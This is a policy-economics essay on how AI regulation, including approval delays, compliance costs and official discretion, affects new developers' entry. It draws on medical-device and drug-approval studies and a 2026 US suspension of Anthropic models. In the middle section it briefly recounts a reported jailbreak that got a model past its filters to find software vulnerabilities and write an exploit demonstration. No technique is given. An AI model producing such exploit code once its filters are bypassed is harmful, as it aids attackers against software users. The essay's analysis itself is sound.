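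AI customers may treat compliance as a sign of safety. SB 53 exempts developers below a revenue threshold from writing a safety framework, but a cautious bank might refuse to buy from a company that doesn't have one. An exempt developer could publish a framework voluntarily, which would probably cost less than losing the bank's business, but it would then be paying part of the cost that the exemption was supposed to remove.

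This effect is likely to be weaker under SB 53 than under the GDPR. A website can break European law by sharing its visitors' data with the wrong supplier, so dropping an unfamiliar supplier reduces its own legal risk. SB 53 doesn't make a bank responsible for its supplier's framework. The effect would be closer to the GDPR's if legislators required business customers to check that an AI developer had complied.

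GDPR had a larger and more direct effect on smartphone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen et al., 2022), cited by O'Keefe and Frazier, found that the regulation caused about a third of the apps on Google's app store to disappear, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. It estimated that the benefit consumers got from the market would ultimately fall by about a third.

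However, the GDPR also restricts what companies may do with personal data and gives individuals rights over it, so some apps may have left because their business was no longer viable, not because of disclosure requirements. App developers are also much more like the small firm in the table than like a frontier laboratory. Many apps earn so little that even a modest fixed cost can exceed everything the developer expects to make. The study is a strong argument against extending biological misuse rules to thousands of small AI companies, but it doesn't show that a similar share of frontier developers would leave.

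### Could AI reduce the cost?

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, a shift they call automated compliance. An AI system could test another model on safety benchmarks, compile a transparency report, monitor for incidents, follow changes in the law, and write to regulators. This could be especially useful to a company too small to employ a compliance officer.

One proposal is for legislators to write a rule now but have it take effect only once AI tools can do the compliance work for less than a set price. This would reduce the risk of burdening young companies too early. The delay is less attractive for biological misuse, because a model could become dangerous before compliance becomes cheap. Legislators could avoid this problem by applying the delay only to smaller developers or only to paperwork.

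Automation would also reduce the largest costs the least. O'Keefe and Frazier limit their prediction to work that can be done on a computer, and accept that some rules will stay expensive. An AI system could help design a laboratory trial and analyse its results, but a developer would still have to recruit hundreds of people, pay them, and wait eight weeks for them to finish.

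## What does waiting for approval cost, and who can afford to wait?

A compliance cost of $2 million would barely affect the hypothetical entrant, but a one-month wait for approval would cost it $50 million. Some of that is money the company spends on staff, computing and rent while it has nothing to sell. The rest comes from its model ageing as rivals release better ones. Investors who don't know when a model will go on sale may also ask for a higher return or refuse to fund it at all, a further loss that is harder to estimate.

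The entry condition, p × R(d) > K + F + b × d, includes the first two losses, because ageing lowers R(d) and b × d is the total of the bills during the wait. The table applies this condition to the hypothetical entrant, which has a development cost of $200 million and a launch worth $300 million that loses 10% of its value each month. The table assumes that approval is certain and that compliance itself costs nothing.

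| Delay | Value of launch | Spending while waiting | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $0 | $100 million |
| One month | $270 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Two months | $243 million | $40 million | $3 million |
| Three months | $219 million | $60 million | −$41 million |

The company breaks even if it waits just over two months. A three-month wait costs it $141 million compared with an immediate launch: $81 million from ageing and $60 million from its monthly bills. A single full review under the 2024 Senate bill could last 90 days. Shorter delays are also costly at these rates. Executive Order 14409 includes a 30-day window, and a suspension of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days.

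The table describes a decision that the company makes before it spends anything. Once it has spent the $200 million, it will usually keep waiting, because a model worth $219 million is worth far more than another month's bills. A delay therefore keeps firms out of the market if they expect it before they invest. If the delay comes as a surprise, it mostly just costs them money, unless they run out of cash and have to quit.

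### How fast does a waiting model age?

The 10% monthly decline is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the model lost no value during a three-month review, the review would cost only $60 million, and the entrant would still expect to gain $40 million.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of how capable language models are. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. Another model overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that between then and June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. A 90-day review would last almost twice as long, so a model that was the most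 capable when its developer finished it would probably be behind by the time officials cleared it.

A model that loses first place can still keep some of its customers, though. The Decoder adds that each new leader now improves on the last by less than in GPT-4's time, so a model that has just lost the lead may be only slightly worse than the one that replaced it. The hypothetical entrant might never have been in the lead anyway.

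Waiting is harder for a developer when customers can soon get an equally good model for free. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. If that gap holds, a developer that waited four months to launch a finished leading model would release it just as an open-weight model of similar ability became available to download. The developer could still sell convenience, support or better safeguards, but it would have trouble charging much for capability alone.

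Both comparisons assume that rivals keep releasing models while the entrant waits. If every developer had to wait three months, the entrant's model would face much the same competitors at launch as it would without the rule. It would launch late but not far behind them, so the 10% decline would be too steep. The decline is more realistic when rivals have already been approved, get approved faster, or don't need approval because they are abroad or below the computing threshold.

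### When nobody knows the date

Suppose officials are equally likely to approve a model immediately or after four months, so the average wait is two months. By the formula, the entrant's expected gain is about $8 million, compared with $3 million if the wait were certain to be two months. The gain is larger because the model loses fewer dollars in each later month than in earlier ones.

But the company must have $280 million available to survive the longer wait, compared with $240 million if it knew the review would take two months. If it raised only $240 million and nobody rescued it, it would go bankrupt halfway through the longer wait. Overall, it would have an even chance of gaining $100 million or losing $240 million, an expected loss of $70 million.

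An established laboratory can cover the extra two months from its other sales, but a start-up has to ask investors, who may charge more for each additional dollar. Rogers (2023), in an early draft of the economics paper *Regulating the Innovators*, models this for medical device companies. A firm that can cover the cost of approval with its own money pays nothing extra, while a firm that must borrow or sell shares pays a financing cost that rises faster and faster with the amount it needs. Two firms with equally good products and equal delays can therefore make different decisions.

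Waiting also ties up investors' money, a cost that the entry condition leaves out. If investors have already put $200 million into a model and want a return of 2% a month, each month that the developer can't sell the model costs about $4 million.

Some evidence suggests that investors care about uncertainty itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main thing that would help the market grow, and 52% named regulatory uncertainty as their top concern. Investors may not act on what they say in surveys, and cryptocurrency is a different business from AI. Still, they complained about not knowing the rules, which a regulator can fix without weakening them.

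### What medical devices show about delay

No country has run a biological approval system for AI models long enough to show how it affects entry, so the best evidence comes from medicine. A study by the Mercatus Center found that in groups of diseases where the FDA had taken three months longer to review drugs in the past, companies had on average one fewer drug in development. This is a correlation, and it could arise partly because some diseases are harder to treat, which might both lengthen reviews and discourage research.

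Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first high-risk medical device of a given kind with the devices that followed it. The first device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for a later one. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

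Approval times fell meaningfully when the FDA published objective guidelines for that kind of device, but had little to do with how novel the technology was. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from officials and companies working out what an application should contain, rather than from officials needing longer to understand a new technology. This problem is likely to be worse for AI, because nobody has agreed on what result a biological test should produce.

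Small firms were also less likely to be first with a new kind of device. This fits the idea that waiting costs them more, but they might also avoid such devices because they can't afford the research.

Stern's 7% is much smaller than the loss to the hypothetical entrant, which loses a quarter of its development cost in one month. If AI models lose value much faster than devices such as heart valves, which don't become obsolete in seven weeks, the device figures understate what the same delay would do to an AI company.

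Rogers looked at what happens when review becomes lighter. The FDA puts devices into three classes. Makers of high-risk Class III devices generally have to provide clinical evidence, and a 2010 survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies found that getting one approved cost $75 million on average. Class II makers usually have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which cost $24 million on average and delayed sales by ten months. Class I makers usually only have to register their factory.

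The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device, such as everyday soft contact lenses, into a class with lighter regulation. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types that moved with similar types that didn't, before and after each change. The FDA made 12 moves from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Manufacturers describe the timing of these moves as unpredictable, and the two groups had followed similar trends for a decade beforehand, so the comparison is fairly convincing.

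After a type of device moved to Class II, the number of firms submitting their first ever device rose by 600%, from a low base of 0.1 firms a year for each type. A type that had attracted about one new company a decade now attracted about seven. Companies that already sold other devices also entered about five times as often, and inventors filed more than twice as many patents.

The quarter of companies with the least experience of FDA review responded by submitting about 850% more devices, while the most experienced quarter submitted about 50% more. Rogers also checked whether the newcomers were owned by large companies, and found that only one of 20 new makers of spinal implants was a subsidiary.

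Strict review had therefore been keeping both newcomers and established companies out of these markets. It isn't clear how much of this was due to waiting, because a move to Class II cut both the delay (d in the entry condition) and the cost of evidence (F).

Rogers' safety results are harder to apply to AI. Serious injuries and deaths did not change consistently after devices moved from Class III to Class II, although the preferred estimate suggested an increase in hospitalisations. After moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%. Rogers argues that they fell because companies had lost a legal defence against injured patients, which gave them a stronger reason to be careful. The threat of a lawsuit would restrain an AI start-up much less, because it could never pay for the damage if its model helped cause an epidemic.

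The device types were also old and well understood. Rogers estimates that moving a device type to the lighter review of Class II no longer makes safety worse once the type is about 30 years old. For a move to Class I, the age is 63. Frontier language models are far younger than either. Although the study is good evidence that heavy review discourages inexperienced firms, it does little to show that an AI regulator could safely do without it.

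Heavy review can also be worth the delay and expense. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used differences between American and European rules on medical devices to estimate the value of testing. Stricter American testing delayed entry and made it more expensive, but doctors and patients learned more about the products. In their model, American policy was about as strict as it should be, and Europe would have gained from more testing. But that benefit depends on buyers learning about quality, so it would be much smaller for tests for biological misuse.

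### Why an impartial official may favour familiar firms

The pattern in drug approval differs from Stern's. The first drug for a disease tends to be approved faster than later ones, and experienced companies tend to wait less than new ones. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, shows that this pattern can appear even if officials treat everyone's interests equally, though critics of regulation often take it as a sign that large companies control the agency.

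In Carpenter's model, an official watches a product being tested and has to choose when to stop watching and approve it. The harm that the official has seen by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the product's true danger, σ measures how noisy the tests are, and z(t) is a random term with a variance of t. Dividing by t gives an estimate of the danger, with a typical error of σ/√t. A review four times as long therefore halves the error. Waiting teaches the official a lot at first and progressively less later on.

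Approving a dangerous product would damage the agency's reputation, and the official can't easily undo it. The official therefore approves only when the benefits exceed both the expected damage and the value of waiting to learn more.

The official knows more about a company that has submitted many products, and so starts with less uncertainty and can decide sooner. This can be true even if the company's safety record is worse than average. An official may decide faster about a firm known to be mediocre than about one that could be excellent or terrible.

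The first company to enter a market has a second advantage. When a disease has no treatment, patients press the agency to approve a drug. Once one is available, the pressure drops, so later drugs wait longer for approval, even if they are better. Carpenter adds that delay costs a large firm less relative to its assets. A delay that an established company could afford might ruin a start-up.

Carpenter, Evan Zucker and other colleagues later tested the model on 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and that the agency eventually approved. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010) reports that approval took longer the later a drug arrived in its market. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of arrival was associated with an extra 3.6 months. The pattern depended on differences between diseases and hardly at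 all on differences between companies, the opposite of what one would expect if companies had been using political influence to protect themselves. The study leaves out drugs that the FDA never approved, so it can't show whether the agency also refused late arrivals more often.

Being familiar to regulators would probably be an advantage in AI too. Officials who had already reviewed five of a laboratory's models would know how it tests, how its filters work and whom to call with a question. Rogers' early draft gives an example of how large the effect can be in devices, where a company with no previous approvals waits two years and a company with one waits a year. If a familiar laboratory waited one month and the hypothetical entrant waited three, the entrant would lose money on a model that would be profitable for the laboratory.

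The advantage of arriving first carries over less well to AI models. Customers who already have several good models have little reason to press officials to approve another. That would hurt a new entrant, but it would hurt a large laboratory's next model in the same way, because that model would also arrive late.

### When delay helps the follower

The approval process favours the first company to enter a drug market but puts the first to enter a device market at a disadvantage. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports Stern's explanation that drugs are fairly uniform and have decades of regulation behind them, while devices vary much more. On the video site of IGERT, an American research training programme, Stern said that slow review of the first device shortens the time its maker has the market to itself, while slow review of later drugs gives the first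 drug's maker longer without competitors.

AI models would at first resemble medical devices more than drugs, because the first model to reach a new level of biological capability would arrive before officials knew how to judge it. Its developer, most likely a large laboratory, would spend months helping to design the test. The next company could copy the format of the application and would know better what officials wanted.

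Delaying the leader even briefly could help a company close behind. Yan found in an Emory University dissertation that the first drug in a class has a market share about 23 percentage points higher than its followers in its first five years, but that followers arriving within two years reduce this advantage. Customers can usually switch AI models more easily than doctors can switch drugs, so the first AI model might not keep its lead for nearly as long.

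Delay therefore favours incumbents in some conditions and newcomers in others.

| If this is true | Delay mainly favours |
|---|---|
| Models already on sale don't need approval | Incumbents, until those models become outdated |
| Officials work faster with developers they know | Incumbents |
| Companies have to fund the wait from their own cash | Incumbents |
| The first model at each new level of capability waits longest | Followers, including newcomers near the frontier |
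| Models below the threshold or from abroad don't need approval | Developers of those models |

Suppose an approval rule takes effect while a large laboratory has one model on sale and a better one almost ready. If approval takes three months, the laboratory loses the extra sales that the better model would have brought in that time. Those sales could be worth more than a new entrant's whole company, far more in fact, but the laboratory's existing customers keep paying in the meantime. If the entrant already has a competing model on sale, it gets three more months against the laboratory's older product. If the entrant's first model is also waiting for approval, the entrant has no customers and gains very little from the laboratory's delay.

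A rule that delays every company equally is most dangerous to one that has not yet launched anything, because a company can afford to wait after its first launch.

### Deadlines

The simplest remedy is to limit how long officials may take. Under the US Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund reviews, and the FDA aims to finish those reviews within set times. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the median review of a new drug took 26.6 months before the act and about 9.9 months in the most recent period, even though the agency approved more drugs. Other things changed over those decades, but a fall of almost two-thirds is hard to explain without the fees and deadlines.

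Governments can also approve AI services quickly. According to the same paper, eleven companies had reportedly received approval to offer their services to the public less than a month after China's rules on generative AI took effect in 2023. This example covers only the fastest approvals, so it doesn't show how long other companies waited.

Deadlines can also affect what officials decide. After the 1992 act, FDA approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then had substantially different records on the market from drugs approved at other times. Carpenter traces flaws in the American system to legislation that tried to balance safety against speed (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008). An official who rushed to approve an AI model that could be used for biological misuse could make a much more serious mistake.

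A rushed official could also refuse more often. If the entrant waited only one month, its launch would be worth $270 million and its costs would be $220 million, so it could accept up to about an 18% chance of refusal and still break even. It would prefer that risk to certain approval after three months, when it would lose money. A firm deadline therefore helps even if it makes officials somewhat stricter, at least for a company whose model ages this quickly.

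Short timetables may harm small companies in another way. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run public tests before it applies. When the testing period is short, the regulator wrongly refuses mainly smaller firms, for which tests are more expensive, and wrongly approves mainly larger ones. When the period is long, the pattern reverses. These results concern the firm's own testing, not the official's review, but they are a reason to limit how long officials take without also limiting the time a small company has to prepare its evidence.

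An American regulator would also face delays of its own. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists two stages of 60 days each for this approval, and argues that Congress would have to exempt an AI licensing system from the Act. With only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, the agency might stay under the limit for now, but it would reach the limit as more companies entered, so a more competitive market would bring these delays.

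### Approval by default

A deadline means little if nothing happens when officials miss it. Under approval by default, the developer may release its model once the deadline passes without a decision. This caps d, so investors know the latest date the wait can end and the company knows how much cash it needs.

Officials can still get around a rule that approves a model by default when the deadline passes. An official who needs more time can refuse the model on the last day, or call the application incomplete and restart the review. The 2024 Senate bill would make this easy, because it sets no deadline for accepting a developer's notice. Default approval would work only with a published list of what an application must contain and a short time limit for checking that the application is complete.

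The more serious problem with approval by default is that when an agency is overloaded or underfunded, models can be released without anyone examining them. Someone who wanted to release a dangerous model could even benefit from submitting it at a busy time. If the model was open-weight, officials couldn't undo the release.

Legislators could therefore limit default approval to hosted models with specified safeguards, and require an explicit decision before a developer publishes a model's weights. This would reduce the danger considerably, but it would leave open-weight developers with the least predictable wait, and many of them compete with closed laboratories largely by being cheaper. Legislators could at least set a firm deadline for these decisions and require officials to refund the fees if they missed it.

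Rules in some industries compensate companies for time lost waiting for approval. European drug makers can get extra protection after their patents expire, and *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a model in which a similar three-year extension for high-risk devices would raise development effort by about 13%. Extra years of exclusive rights would do little for an AI company whose product loses value because rivals have built something better.

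Officials could instead start their review earlier. Since 2012 the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy programme has given companies with promising drugs for serious diseases guidance from senior regulators throughout development. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) says the programme brought drugs to market sooner while maintaining safety standards. An AI regulator could similarly review a developer's safeguards and testing plan while the model was still in training, leaving only the final test results to review at the end. It would have to offer this to unknown companies as readily as to large ones, or the head start would go to large companies, which need it least.

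### Lighter review for models that add nothing new

Officials could let developers skip the full review if they show that their model is no more capable than those already on sale, since such a model probably gives an attacker little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Makers of Class II medical devices similarly show that their product is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

This would help the hypothetical entrant a lot if its first model was slightly behind the frontier, as a newcomer's often is. If the full review took three months and the lighter one two weeks, the entrant would expect to gain about $75 million under the lighter review instead of losing $41 million under the full one. The developer extending the frontier would wait longest, and in most years that would be an incumbent.

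The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, criticised the equivalence route for devices as insufficient to assure safety. One difficulty is that if each AI model is allowed to be slightly more capable than the one before, the twentieth could be far more dangerous than the first, even if every application in between looked harmless. Officials could prevent this by comparing each new model with a fixed reference model that has passed a full review.

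Equally capable models can pose different risks. If the reference model is safe because of filters on its developer's servers, an open-weight model with the same knowledge is not equivalent to it. Officials would need to compare the models as people will use them, so a new open-weight model would need an open-weight reference.

A newcomer would also lack the private results from earlier models that a large laboratory could use for the comparison. A regulator could offset this disadvantage by running a standard set of biological tests on each reference model and letting any developer run the same tests on its own model in a secure setting. The regulator would need to publish only the score that a new model must not exceed, not the questions or the dangerous details. Stern's finding about published guidelines suggests that this would speed up reviews for everyone and help first-time applicants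 most.

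## What happens when officials can decide whether a model is released?

A deadline limits how long officials take to decide, but if no published standard binds them, the decision is still at their discretion. A company then has to guess its chance of approval before it spends anything on a model.

No US law requires approval for an AI model, since Congress has passed neither of the Senate bills. But in June 2026 federal officials forced a leading model off the market for 18 days and asked another laboratory to limit its launch to customers the government had seen and cleared. The officials were worried about cyberattacks, not biological weapons, so we can't use the episode to judge how well they assess biological risk. It is evidence only of how officials use their discretion and which companies can cope with it.

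### An order that disclaimed licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how capable a model is at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Officials would help choose those partners.

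The order bars any reading of its section on frontier models as authorising a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The order is not a pre-approval rule under the release test, because a developer that declined to take part could still lawfully release its model.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access, but Trump called off its signing because he worried it would be too burdensome. The blogger thezvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, welcomed the shorter period but predicted that no major laboratory would feel free to refuse. He also quoted the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who noted that the 30-day limit applies to only part of the process. The order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for officials to give their views on the trusted partners. Chilson warned that officials could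 use these gaps to "pick winners and losers".

Delays outside the 30-day limit could easily matter more than the limit itself. If officials took a month to decide that the hypothetical entrant's model was covered, used their 30 days, and then took another month to agree on partners, the company would have waited three months and lost money.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable was the filtered public release, while Mythos went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The later 5.1 versions followed the same arrangement.

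Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic and the government also disagreed over who could use Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

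The immediate cause was a report from Amazon. Its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past some of Fable's filters, and they told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every laboratory's frontier models. The Decoder (2026) says executives from other technology companies reportedly also raised concerns about Fable.

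The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, later wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused and that the government then acted reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, use either model.

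This was the "deemed export" rule that can also complicate biological testing. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, and some of its employees were foreign, so by ten that night it had switched off both models for everyone. It kept selling its older models.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by June 14, but talks had stalled by June 16. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that there were "appropriate safeguards" for "certain trusted partners". Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was available to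 the public again the next day.

Anthropic had to make concessions in return, and none of them came from a rule that another developer could look up. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a significant amount of computing power. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports Lutnick's account that Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on releases of "future models".

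The government had to follow very little procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in July that the decision hadn't gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences. But Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular item, which the Commerce Department can send without their approval. Under New York's RAISE Act, by comparison, the state would have to persuade a court to stop a developer.

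### Was the danger real?

Officials feared that hostile actors would bypass Fable's filters and use the model to find weaknesses in software. DW reports particular concern about the military and intelligence services of countries such as Russia and China. Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call". He said that the government had evaluated the risk itself, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for assessing models.

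Anthropic's reply was mainly about uplift. Its June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, that Anthropic had received only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic later tested eight other models and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, suspending Fable took almost nothing away from an attacker who knew about the technique.

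Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could repeat the test. The government hasn't published its own evaluation.

There is still a reasonable case for caution. Fable had been public for three days, and a bypass that reveals something harmless may be a sign that a worse one exists. Before launch, testers had spent thousands of hours on the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour. But Anthropic accepted that someone would probably find one eventually. If officials believed that a serious cyberattack was possible, they might have considered a few weeks of lost sales acceptable.

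This supports a short pause, but not the way officials imposed it. They could have given written reasons, or stated what Anthropic had to show to get its models back. No laboratory could meet a demand for filters that nobody can bypass, since every laboratory's filters have weaknesses. Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Critics of discretion worry most about the fact that the government didn't apply it across the industry.

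It is also unclear whether the order was lawful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Part of the difficulty, Reddie explains, is that export controls usually concern something that crosses a border, but Anthropic's model stayed on American servers while foreign customers sent it requests. He also notes that open-weight models have so far avoided these restrictions, because nobody can contain a model after its developer has published it. The power officials used against Fable would therefore have been far less useful against an open-weight model with the same abilities.

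In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls this informal system a "licensing system in disguise" and argues that it may be worse than an FDA for AI. He opposes an FDA for AI too, but points out that the FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, explain its decisions, and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

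He also claims that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic had worked with the government to test the model's safeguards before launch and was suspended anyway. Kessler's testimony is better evidence. He told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order.

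### The request to OpenAI

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 returned to selected organisations, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI did this at the administration's request. It gave officials the names of proposed customers, and they gave feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but said it didn't want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default". Its own tests had put the main model, Sol, below the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety framework.

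CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on July 9, 13 days after the limited one.

Officials publicly disagreed about whether they were approving models for release. When they lifted the controls on Fable, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. A week later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

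Both descriptions are accurate in a way. No statute stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. But officials had just shut down a competitor's best model with 90 minutes' warning, so OpenAI would have taken a serious risk by refusing. A rule can pass the release test on paper and still work as a licence if officials can use another power against anyone who ignores them.

Officials who can decide whether a model is released may also choose which customers get it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". A newcomer might find such selection harder to deal with than OpenAI did. The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 first were mostly the sort that already buy from large suppliers. A start-up that sold mainly to small businesses might have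 no customers on an official list, in which case permission to sell only to trusted partners would help it very little.

### Whom did it hurt?

Giving officials discretion over releases does not always protect incumbents, although that is the usual claim. In June 2026 it hurt Anthropic, one of the largest, which had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI, another incumbent, also had to wait.

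This isn't very surprising, since officials look hardest at the most capable models, and those mostly belong to large laboratories. A newcomer whose first model was six months behind the frontier might never have received a letter. Large companies also have longer histories with the government, which can include quarrels. In Carpenter's model, officials are impartial and familiarity speeds up approval. If officials can act on a grudge, being well known may instead be a disadvantage.

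Although discretion hurt an incumbent, it didn't necessarily help newcomers. Customers who lost Fable could switch to OpenAI or Google, or go back to Anthropic's older models. No published evidence shows where they went, but most of the obvious alternatives also came from large laboratories.

It also does not show that a newcomer would have survived the same treatment. Anthropic could keep selling its other models, and it had worked with government testers for nearly two years. It had senior engineers in Washington within two days, trained a new filter in under three weeks, and offered the government computing power. No small firm has been through this, so I can only infer, but I think it's unlikely that many could have negotiated a return in 18 days. At a small firm, the engineers building the new filter would probably be the same people officials wanted to question.

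If the small firm did get the suspension lifted in 18 days, or 0.6 of a month, the hypothetical entrant would still gain about $70 million instead of $100 million. Treated as a delay, the suspension would cost it about $18 million in lost value and $12 million in bills. The danger is that the suspension would last longer, or that customers would leave for good. A bank that had built software around the entrant's only model would have no other model from that firm to switch to if it were suspended on a Friday evening.

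A biological case might also take longer to resolve. Amazon had reported a specific technique, so Anthropic could block it and officials could check that the block worked. If officials were instead worried because tests could not rule out that a model would help someone make a pathogen, the developer might have no single fault to fix.

### A rulebook that only some developers have read

Events after June seem to strengthen the case that discretion favours incumbents. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it, and that much of the industry still didn't know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reported that OpenAI,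 Anthropic and Google had already reviewed a draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

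Unlike a newcomer, an incumbent that has read the draft can plan its tests and launch date around it, though the newcomer may be able to ask about the draft. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted by thezvi, adds that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they are training is covered.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because detailed tests for cyberattacks or biological misuse could help attackers. But officials can keep the test secret and publish the threshold. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the example of encryption, where American export rules have for decades specified the key lengths that trigger a review, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. For biological misuse, officials could publish the amount of computing or the score on a public question set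 above which a developer must notify them. Developers would then know whether the rule applied to them without learning anything that would help them make a weapon.

### What a 70% chance of approval costs

Officials' discretion affects the entry condition mainly through p, the chance of approval. Suppose the hypothetical entrant thinks it has a 70% chance, with no delay and no compliance cost. The expected value of its launch is then 0.7 × $300 million, or $210 million, against a development cost of $200 million. Even though approval is likely, its expected gain falls from $100 million to $10 million.

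| Chance of approval | Expected gain, hypothetical entrant | Expected gain, thin-margin entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | $5 million |
| 90% | $70 million | −$15.5 million |
| 70% | $10 million | −$56.5 million |
| 60% | −$20 million | −$77 million |

The hypothetical entrant breaks even when the chance of approval is two in three. The thin-margin entrant needs about a 98% chance, so it would stay out if it thought there was a one in thirty chance of refusal. The losses from refusal are much bigger than the $2 million that a transparency-only rule might cost.

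The 70% figure is invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real one. Both of the large laboratories eventually released their models, but that is very little evidence about a newcomer's chances of releasing its own.

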